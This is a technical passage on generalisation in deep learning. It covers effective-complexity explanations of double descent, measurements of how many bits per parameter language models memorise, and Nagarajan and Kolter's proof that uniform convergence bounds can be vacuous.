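The peak may depend partly on what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-ran Belkin's experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment first adds parameters by giving a single tree more leaves. Once that tree can grow no further, the only way to add parameters is to average several trees. Adding only leaves produced the classical U-shaped error curve or one that levelled off, and adding only trees never raised the error. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

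They then replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For $n$ training examples and any $q$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_q$, the effective number of parameters is

$$p=\frac nq\sum_{j=1}^{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2.$$

A vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours gives each a weight of $1/k$, so $p=n/k$. With 10,000 examples and ten neighbours, $p$ is 1,000. Averaging each prediction over more labels lowers $p$.

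In linear regression with more features than examples, $p$ stays at $n$ on the training inputs, but on new inputs it falls as features are added. Test error followed a U-shaped curve for all three methods when plotted against $p$ on new inputs. In a similar model with random features, Nakkiran and colleagues report that EMC equals the number of features, so it keeps rising while $p$ on new inputs falls. EMC measures how much data the procedure could fit, while $p$ measures how one fitted model uses the data it has.

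Curth and colleagues left the question open for deep networks. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the count to simple networks by treating each small training update as approximately linear. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Beyond the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising when measured on training images but fell when measured on test images. This result does not settle the question for the ResNets and Transformers in Nakkiran's experiments, which are much deeper.

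*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a related explanation for both linear models and networks. As the number of parameters grows beyond the threshold, the signal spreads across more of them, so the data determine each one less strongly and the effective dimensionality falls. Curth and colleagues had already objected to an earlier measure of this type, based on the curvature of the training loss, because that measure does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression.

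A newer measure gives a mixed verdict. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, start from the features $\varphi(x)$ that a model computes for each input. If two inputs have nearly parallel feature vectors, the model can hardly treat them differently. Their feature-similarity complexity is

$$\mathrm{FC}=1-\mathbb E_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')}{\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\varphi(x')\rVert}\right)^2\right],$$

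where $x$ and $x'$ are independent random inputs. It is 0 if all feature vectors are parallel, 1 if they are all at right angles, and 0.75 if every pair meets at 60 degrees.

For a network, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, and these change during training. Allerbo and Schön therefore average the complexity over training steps, weighting each step by how much it lowers the loss. If the complexity is 0.2 while the loss falls by 0.9, and then 0.8 while the loss falls by another 0.1, the average is 0.26.

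With this measure on the horizontal axis, double descent remained for random features and random forests, whose features Allerbo and Schön treat as constant. It disappeared for gradient boosting and for networks with one hidden layer, because the largest models had lower complexity than some smaller ones. The network experiments used only 1,000 training images of 8 by 8 pixels. Part of the original effect on MNIST came from how the networks were initialised. Belkin's smaller networks started from the trained weights of the previous network and the larger ones from random weights, and the second descent began at the size where the initialisation changed.

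Allerbo and Schön also object that $p$ is too close to test error to explain it. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on new data is $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$, and they conclude that double descent cannot appear when error is plotted against $p$. Their proof does not establish this for real labels, which also contain a signal, because $p$ does not measure how well the model captures that signal. But the formula shows that $p$ tracks the part of the error that comes from noise, which is the part that causes the peak in double descent.

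With fixed features, their own measure does not depend on the labels, so the same-bound argument applies to it. For networks, the labels can affect the measure through the features that training produces.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026) call the EMC account intuitive but descriptive. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, they trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with either 20 or 100 per cent of the labels replaced by random ones. They compared the predictions of single networks trained by SGD to predictions averaged over eight noisy training chains. The average approximates a Bayesian prediction, which weighs all plausible parameter settings. Test loss for the single networks had the usual peak near the threshold, but test loss for the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

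With fully random labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.303$. At the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they assigned high probabilities to wrong classes. Averaging their predictions evened out these probabilities and reduced the loss to 2.303.

With 20 per cent noise, averaging at least 32 ordinary SGD networks also stopped test error from rising between widths 8 and 10. Averaging did not change each network's EMC, so EMC can indicate where a peak may occur but not how high it will be.

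Double descent may also matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because of regularisation and early stopping. This fits the EMC hypothesis, because a procedure that stops well before training error reaches zero has an EMC below the sample size and so never reaches the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, a peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100 that remained even with optimal early stopping.

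### Measuring EMC directly

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measure EMC. They train a network on a small random sample. If it reaches 100 per cent training accuracy, they draw a larger sample, start again from new random weights, and repeat until the network fails. After a failure they try three more random seeds, in case the first run was unlucky. The EMC is the size of the largest sample that the network fitted perfectly.

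A network can also fail because training stopped too soon. To rule this out, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues require every run to end at a minimum of the loss, which they check in three ways:

- The gradient over all the training examples must be smaller than a threshold, which they set by hand for each type of network.
- The average training loss must not have fallen for ten epochs in a row.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, must have no eigenvalue below $-0.01$. A clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the network would be at a saddle point from which training could still improve.

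This measure differs slightly from the one Nakkiran and colleagues defined. Theirs allows an average training error of up to 10 per cent, while this version requires a perfect fit in at least one of four runs. A network that fits the samples perfectly half the time would pass with a probability of about 94 per cent. Lowering the required accuracy to 98 per cent made no significant difference. Training to a minimum also removes training time as a variable, so this version cannot describe double descent within a single run.

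Ordinary datasets are too small for such measurements. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so the experiment did not show how many more they could have fitted. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore used a generative model to produce 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each set-up, and by default used SGD without weight decay or data augmentation.

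### What networks can fit

Networks fitted far fewer images with random labels than with true ones. With random labels, the number of images they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters but stayed well below it, whereas linear regression can fit about one example per parameter. This is compatible with the earlier random-label experiments, in which the parameters far outnumbered the images. With true labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, but MLPs did not.

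Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way lowered the EMC of convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, but did not change that of MLPs. MLPs could fit more images of pure noise than real images with true labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that noise images are easy to separate because they lie far apart. Convolutional networks instead fitted far more real images than noise images.

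Convolutional networks had a higher EMC than MLPs or vision transformers of the same size, even when the images were randomly labelled. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so better generalisation cannot be the only reason for the difference. The convolutional architecture seems to make better use of each parameter, even when the network is only memorising labels.

On CIFAR-100 with true labels, convolutional networks fitted more images with SGD than with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the whole training set. This is surprising if the randomness of SGD acts as a regulariser that limits capacity. But the advantage disappeared with random labels, so SGD does not seem to increase the network's ability to store arbitrary labels. Its higher EMC on true labels may reflect better generalisation.

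Merging CIFAR-100 classes at random made true labels easier to fit and random labels harder. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues explain the second result by the network's tendency to give similar images the same label. With few classes, random labelling gives many unrelated images the same label, which goes against that tendency.

Two regularisers, weight decay and label smoothing, lowered EMC. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, improved generalisation but did not lower EMC, even when the labels were random. So a method can improve generalisation without reducing the number of arbitrary labels a network can fit.

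### Predicting generalisation from the gap

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues next asked whether a network's preference for true labels predicts how well it generalises. They measured the preference as the relative increase in EMC,

$$\frac{\mathrm{EMC}_{\text{true}}-\mathrm{EMC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{EMC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A network that can fit 30,000 images with true labels and 20,000 with random ones would score 50 per cent, because it fits 50 per cent more images when the labels are true. Across networks of different sizes, those with higher scores tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The correlation was $-0.928$ for convolutional networks and $-0.869$ for MLPs, so a linear fit would account for about 86 and 76 per cent of the variation in the gap, respectively.

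Part of this relationship is expected, because good generalisation directly raises the EMC on true labels. A network that predicts 99 per cent of new images correctly already fits nearly all of the next correctly labelled images. If the labels are random and there are ten classes, it has to change its prediction for about nine images in ten. The score may therefore be partly an indirect measure of the generalisation it is used to predict. The networks also differed in size, which could affect both the score and the gap.

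The same-bound argument does not rule out EMC as an explanation, because EMC changes with the labels. But no theorem bounds test error in terms of EMC, and two of the learners from the four-point example show that EMC alone is not enough for such a bound. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches from minus to plus at 0.5. The lookup table and the combined learner both fit every sample, so both have infinite EMC whether the labels are true or random. After 1,000 correctly labelled examples, the lookup table still has a true error of 1/2, while the combined learner's is about 0.1 per cent on average. Any bound that used only EMC would have to hold for the lookup table, so it would be vacuous for the combined learner too.

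A measured EMC also applies only to the training procedure and settings used. Another learning rate or optimiser might fit more examples with the same architecture, so a failure to fit does not show that the network cannot represent the labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few settings for each factor and that other criteria for a successful fit could change the values. Predicting generalisation from EMC requires a series of training runs on both true and random labels, whereas one run and a held-out test set are enough to measure the generalisation gap directly.

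## Measuring memorisation in language models in bits

Effective model complexity (EMC) is the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. This suits classifiers, because each example has one label and the network's answer is either right or wrong. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and several tokens are usually reasonable, so it may never predict every token of a text correctly even if it has memorised much of the text. Correct predictions are also not always evidence of memorisation, since a model can complete "two plus two equals" without having stored that sentence, though it can hardly complete a random eight-digit number it has not seen. Texts also differ in how much there is to memorise, so counting them would treat a short phrase and a telephone directory alike.

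### Prediction as compression

Researchers instead measure how much a model helps to compress a text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, gives each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, whose length equals the probability the model gives that text. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify the interval. A text with probability 1/8 might have the interval from 0.5 to 0.625, which contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.100 in binary, so the three digits 100 identify it.

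In general, a text $x$ to which the model gives probability $p(x)$ needs about

$$\ell(x)=-\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits per text. As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out, ordinary training of a language model already minimises this code length.

The receiver needs the same model to decode the message, so if training shortens the code for a text, the trained model must contain information that helps reconstruct that text. This information may be about the language in general or about this text in particular.

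### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, proposed a way to separate the two. They call the information a model contains about a specific dataset unintended memorisation, and the information it contains about the process that generated the data generalisation. Let $X$ be the dataset, $\Theta$ the true process and $\hat\Theta$ the trained model, and let $H$ be entropy, the average number of bits that the best possible code needs. Then

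$$\text{total memorisation}=H(X)-H(X\mid\hat\Theta),$$

$$\text{unintended memorisation}=H(X\mid\Theta)-H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta),$$

and generalisation is the total minus the unintended part. Someone who knows $\Theta$ already knows every regularity in the data. If the trained model still helps that person to shorten the code, it must contain details of the particular dataset.

Nobody knows the true process behind written language, and entropy is an average over all the datasets that the process could have produced. In practice, Morris and colleagues use code lengths for entropy and a second language model, the reference model, for the true process. The unintended memorisation of a single text is then

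$$u(x)=\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)-\ell_{\text{trained}}(x)\big).$$

The result cannot be negative, because someone with both models can use whichever gives the shorter code.

Suppose a text of 20 tokens takes 220 bits without any model, 70 bits with the reference model and 45 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves 175 bits. Of these, 25 are unintended memorisation, because the reference model could not save them, and the other 150 are generalisation. If the trained model needed 80 bits, its unintended memorisation would be zero.

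The measured amount of memorisation depends on the choice of reference model. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) objects that a model may predict a text better than the reference model does because it has learned reusable patterns better, without having stored the text. If the reference model had itself memorised the text, the measure would be too low.

### Capacity from random strings

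Random strings remove the need for an estimated reference, because the distribution that generated them is known. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2048=11$ bits, so each string carries 704. No string gives any information about another, so a model that encodes a training string in 100 bits has stored 604 bits about it. Random labels on images serve the same purpose for classifiers.

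The total number of stored bits rises as the dataset grows and then levels off. Morris and colleagues define the capacity of a learning algorithm $\mathcal A$ as the largest total over all datasets:

$$\text{Capacity}(\mathcal A)=\max_X\ \text{mem}\big(X,\mathcal A(X)\big),$$

where $\text{mem}$ is total memorisation. They estimated it by training each model on random datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each, and taking the highest total. Across models of different widths and depths, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

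Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of the random strings. It can therefore store all of a training set of 1,000 strings. A set of 10,000 strings carries 7.04 million bits, and the model can store only about half of those bits, an average of 360 per string.

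A model with 1 billion parameters would have a capacity of 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 327 million random tokens from the 2,048-token vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, so the same model could hold 225 million.

This example is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues estimated capacity from models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They used larger models, of about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only to test a prediction about real text.

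Stored bits also set a minimum on the number of different models that training can produce. To distinguish $2^k$ equally likely datasets, training must be able to end in at least $2^k$ different parameter settings. A million-parameter model that stores 3.6 million bits of random data must therefore have at least about $2^{3{,}600{,}000}$ reachable settings.

### Real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing duplicates. As the reference, they used a large model trained on the full range of the data. Unintended memorisation rose as they added text until the dataset outgrew the model's capacity, and then it fell. With random strings, the total had levelled off instead.

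Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to rely on patterns that passages share. But part of the fall comes from the measure. A small model trained on a large dataset eventually predicts most passages worse than the large reference model does, and the formula then gives zero even if the small model has stored something about them.

Morris and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the reference model. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets always did. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell, then levelled off at almost the rate at which the models correctly guessed the rest of 10,000 passages they had never seen.

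The larger models were used to test a formula for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's loss whether a given passage was in its training set. Its predictions depend on the model's capacity divided by the number of training passages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model has about 300 bits of capacity per passage when it trains on 19 million passages and about 33 when it trains on 171 million. The formula predicted scores of 0.95 and 0.55 for these two cases, and the measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect inference. The formula was less accurate between these extremes.

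### How the data affect the amount stored

Capacity is a maximum over datasets, so it does not depend on the text a model is trained on. It therefore cannot explain why a model learns something general from web text but not from random strings. Unintended memorisation does depend on the data, since a model with the same architecture and optimiser may store most of a small dataset but very little about each passage in a large one.

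*Hubble* (2025) provides evidence at a larger scale, from models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English. Some of the training data contained inserted texts, such as book passages and invented biographies. When a password appeared only once, models trained on the smaller corpus memorised it better than models trained on the larger one. Limited capacity may not be the only reason, because a larger corpus also gives the model more time to forget. Other Hubble models did forget inserted texts that stopped appearing during training.

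The 2025 paper described the fall in unintended memorisation as the start of "grokking", in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. The version presented at the 2026 ICML conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word from its abstract but still reports that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise.

A model can generalise before its memory is full, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo a prime number. They first used random labels to estimate a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 equations, and storing the answers as if they were random takes about 43,300 bits, which should fit in a model with about 55,000 parameters. Yet somewhat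 larger models generalised at once, without first memorising the answers.

Song and Ye explain this by noting that small models learn the rule faster than they can memorise an equally large set of random answers, whereas large models memorise faster. The model size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation correlated with the size at which grokking began, though the two sizes were not the same. Memorisation slowed sharply as the data took up more of a model's capacity. In Song and Ye's fitted curve, filling 10 per cent of capacity takes about 37 epochs and filling half takes about 3,100.

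### Facts and strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already reported that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They gave imaginary people random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects, employers and genders, then generated English biographies that stated these facts in many different ways.

Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits. There are 160 million possible names, so in a dataset of 100,000 people each name adds $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/100{,}000)\approx10.6$ bits. The whole dataset therefore contains about 5.8 million bits. If a model has learned the facts imperfectly, Allen-Zhu and Li subtract its remaining loss on the names and facts from this total. They leave out the loss on the surrounding wording, because a phrase such as "was born on" contains no information about the person.

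They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and presented each fact 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly whenever it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 3.2 million parameters are enough for the 100,000 people. With only 100 presentations of each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

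*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 3.6 bits per parameter as a refinement of the 2-bit figure and uses a range of 2 to 4 to relate a model's size to the facts it stores. But the two figures measure different things. The 3.6-bit figure is for exact strings that are repeated in the same form during training. The 2-bit figure is for facts that appear in varied sentences and that the model can later give in answer to a question. To learn these facts, the model must also learn English and learn to recognise when differently worded sentences state the same fact, and the 2-bit figure doesn't include the information needed for either. A model may therefore hold more than 2 bits of information per parameter.

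Under Morris and colleagues' definition, unintended memorisation also includes useful facts. A stored birthday counts, even if training was meant to teach it, because knowing how the biographies were generated does not help to guess a particular person's birthday.

Irrelevant training data can reduce how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold when seven-eighths of the training tokens came from irrelevant biographies and each useful fact was presented 100 times. Even with 1,000 presentations of each useful fact, models stored only about 77 per cent as much as they did after 100 presentations without the irrelevant text. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

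### Replications and disputes

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters that they had already trained on Wikipedia text. They either trained all the parameters or froze them and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. The results, in bits per trained parameter, rose with training time:

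| What they trained | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Large adapter on all layers | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Small adapter on MLP layers | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Small adapter on attention layers | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The value for the whole model is close to Morris and colleagues' 3.83 for 32-bit numbers. Our value was still rising by a few per cent with each doubling of training time, so these figures are lower bounds. The two small adapters have almost the same number of parameters, yet one stores 1.5 times as much as the other. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored less per additional parameter than the MLP layers, which process each position separately.

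Tan and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed the training method. They planted secret two-digit codes in a set of questions and answers. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, the model stored 92 per cent of the bits in these codes. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model when it produces a correct answer, it stored none, because it rarely guessed a code. The amount memorised therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data.

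Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows only in proportion to model size. They attribute this result to limited tuning and short training. If the batch size and number of steps are fixed, for instance, a model sees each item a tenth as often when the dataset is ten times as large. They tuned each model extensively, showed it each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, with only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token.

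The embedding table, however, gained a row for every new entity and held 99 per cent of the parameters in the largest model. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their results show that tuning matters, but do not refute the claim that models store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic pattern holds when the table has a fixed size.

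The constant varies with the task and the model. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.0 bits per parameter for an image model and 1.7 for a time-series model. Extra computation does not seem to raise it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares models that pass their input through the same layers once, four times or eight times, and finds that all three store the same number of bits from synthetic biographies.

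### Averages and particular texts

A limit on total storage does not limit how much a model can memorise of any one text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could extract almost the entire book word for word by prompting the model with the book's first few words.

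At 3.6 bits per parameter, this model could store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which averages less than 0.02 bits per token. Models do not divide their capacity evenly, so this average can understate how much the model remembers of a particular book. Popular books probably appear many times in web data, in copies and quotations, whereas Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their real text. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret when it appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times.

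## Whether restricting the class to reachable hypotheses rescues the bounds

The random-label experiments show that uniform convergence over the effective capacity $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$, the set of hypotheses training can reach on some dataset, gives vacuous bounds. But that set includes hypotheses the algorithm returns only for random labels, and a bound for real photographs doesn't need to cover them. The natural solution is to choose one distribution, keep only the hypotheses the algorithm returns on typical datasets from it, and apply uniform convergence to this smaller set.

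Restricting the class to reachable hypotheses works for the combined learner in the four-point example, because that learner returns only threshold rules on threshold data. The same-bound argument does not rule out the restriction working for networks too. True and random labels come from different distributions, so each has its own set of reachable hypotheses and its own bound.

### The tightest possible bound

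Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that restricting the class to reachable hypotheses can fail to rescue the bounds. They define the smallest bound that uniform convergence could give for a particular algorithm and distribution. If this bound is vacuous, so are all other uniform convergence bounds. They fix the initial weights and the order of the examples, so each dataset $S$ leads to a single hypothesis $h_S$.

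Let $m$ be the sample size and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Choose a collection $\mathcal S_\delta$ of datasets of size $m$ whose total probability is at least $1-\delta$. These count as the typical datasets, and the bound may ignore the rest. Let $\mathcal H_\delta$ be the set of hypotheses $h_S$ for all $S$ in $\mathcal S_\delta$. The tightest bound, $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$, is the smallest value of

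$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S_\delta}\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\big|L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big|$$

that any choice of $\mathcal S_\delta$ can achieve. A smaller set of hypotheses would leave out some that the algorithm returns on typical datasets, so the bound would no longer cover the algorithm with probability $1-\delta$.

The dataset and the hypothesis vary separately in this formula, so a hypothesis trained on one typical dataset must have a small gap on every typical dataset, not just its own.

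An example in Nagarajan's thesis shows that the bound can remain useless even when the class is restricted to reachable hypotheses. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a fixed rule labels them. The learner returns a copy of this rule that is wrong only at $-x$ for each training input $x$. Its training error is zero, and so is its true error, because a new input almost never coincides with one of these points. Replacing each training input $x$ with $-x$ and labelling it correctly gives a mirrored dataset that is as probable as the original, because the distribution is symmetric, but the returned rule gets every example in it wrong. The gap between true error and error on the mirrored dataset is 1, so the bound is 1 too.

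### A linear classifier

Ordinary gradient training can have the same effect. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main example, each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise part, $x_2$, is unrelated to the label and has $N$ independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance $32/N$.

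The classifier computes $h(x)=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero. One pass of gradient training with a learning rate of 1 adds $yx$ to the weights for each training example, which gives

$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y^{(i)}x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal parts all add up in the same direction, while the noise parts point in unrelated directions.

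Suppose, for illustration, that $m=1{,}000$ and $N=1{,}024{,}000$. The score of an example is $y\,h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. For a new example, the signal contributes $2mu\cdot2u=4m\lVert u\rVert^2=4$ to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1024\,m/N}=1$. The classifier makes a mistake only if the noise falls below $-4$, which happens with probability about 0.00003.

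A training example has a much higher score, because its own noise vector is part of $w_2$. The dot product of that vector with itself is its squared length, about 32, which raises the score to about 36. If only the noise part of the example changes sign, the 32 becomes $-32$ and the score falls to about $-28$.

| Example | Signal | Own noise vector | Other noise vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
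| New example | 4 | none | $0\pm1$ | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | $+32$ | $0\pm1$ | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | $-32$ | $0\pm1$ | about $-28$ |

The classifier is therefore right on all the training examples and almost all new ones, but wrong on every noise-negated copy.

### Why the bound is close to 1

Let $S'$ be the dataset $S$ with the noise negated in every example. Gaussian noise with mean 0 is symmetric about 0 and does not depend on the label, so $S$ and $S'$ are equally probable.

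Now take any collection $\mathcal S_\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ and draw $S$ at random. Each of these events has a probability of at most $\delta$:

- $S$ lies outside $\mathcal S_\delta$.
- $S'$ lies outside $\mathcal S_\delta$.
- The true error of $h_S$ is greater than $\epsilon$.
- $h_S$ classifies at least one example in $S'$ correctly.

The probability that at least one of them happens is at most $4\delta$. If $\delta$ is below 1/4, there must be a dataset $S$ for which none of them happens. Then $h_S$ belongs to $\mathcal H_\delta$ and $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$, so

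$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}\ \ge\ \big|L_D(h_S)-L_{S'}(h_S)\big|\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon.$$

With the numbers above, the bound is at least 0.9999, although the true error is about 0.00003.

The bound cannot exclude every dataset on which some hypothesis does badly, even though each hypothesis does badly on very few. $\mathcal S_\delta$ has to be the same for all hypotheses, and different hypotheses fail on different datasets. Every dataset is the noise-negated version of another, so excluding all the bad datasets would exclude every dataset.

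Nagarajan and Kolter prove the general result in Theorem 3.1. For any $\epsilon>0$ and $\delta<1/4$, if $N$ is at least a constant times the larger of $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\epsilon)$, then the generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, but $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. The theorem also covers losses that penalise small margins, which many bounds for networks use.

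More familiar bounds fail in the same example. A standard Rademacher bound for linear classifiers is proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}{\gamma\sqrt m},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest score on the training data. The weights have length $\lVert w\rVert\approx6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and $\gamma$ is about 36, so the ratio is about 0.94. It does not shrink with more data, because the weights grow as fast as $\sqrt m$.

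Describing the weights more precisely would not help. The theorem applies even if every hypothesis in the class has $w_1$ exactly equal to $2mu$, no matter how $w_2$ is restricted to typical values. Nagarajan and Kolter also consider bounds that assign a different value to each hypothesis, for example according to the length of its weights. For most training sets, these bounds are still at least $1-\epsilon$ for the learned hypothesis.

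### A network on two spheres

The linear example has more noise coordinates than training examples, so Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a more ordinary setting. They trained a network to distinguish points spread evenly over two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. They trained it by SGD with batches of 64, on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and stopped once 99 per cent of the training points had a margin of at least 10.

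Test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The researchers then moved each training point along its radius to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new set has the same distribution as the training set, because the points are uniformly distributed over the spheres in both cases. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points.

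In 1,000 dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly at right angles from the centre, so they lie about 1.4 apart. A moved point is only 0.1 from its original training point, which has the opposite label. In plots, the decision boundary bent around the training points, so that each training point's nearest point on the other sphere fell on the wrong side. New points are far from these bends, so the bends hardly affect the test error.

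The researchers measured the misclassification in this experiment but did not prove it. They did prove a similar failure for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations in which training changes only the output weights. That failure requires the number of noise coordinates to grow only with the logarithm of the sample size.

### Norm-based bounds on MNIST

On real data, Nagarajan and Kolter tested bounds that researchers had already published. After the random-label experiments, many theorists had tried to describe the networks that SGD reaches by the size of their weights. Two such bounds, by Bartlett and co-authors and by Neyshabur and co-authors, add a complexity term to the proportion of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. Apart from factors that do not change with training, this term is

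$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt m}\ \prod_k\lVert W_k\rVert_2\times\text{dist}.$$

Here $W_k$ contains the weights of layer $k$, and its spectral norm $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector. The last factor measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, relative to the spectral norms.

The networks had 1,024 units per layer and were trained on MNIST digits one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the training set size $m$ increased, test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$. Both bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Doubling the training set therefore lowered the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60 per cent. The older VC bounds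 based on the number of parameters are very large, but they shrink as $1/\sqrt m$.

The distance from initialisation had looked more promising when Nagarajan varied network width, since it mostly stayed the same or fell as networks got wider. Measuring distance from a better central point would not stop it growing with the sample size $m$. The distance between two networks that started from the same weights and learned from different samples also grew with $m$, as did the distance between networks trained on the same sample in a different order. Yet all the networks on the straight line between two such solutions had about the same test error. The set of parameters that training reaches therefore spreads out as the sample grows, but the accuracy of the networks in it does not vary correspondingly more.

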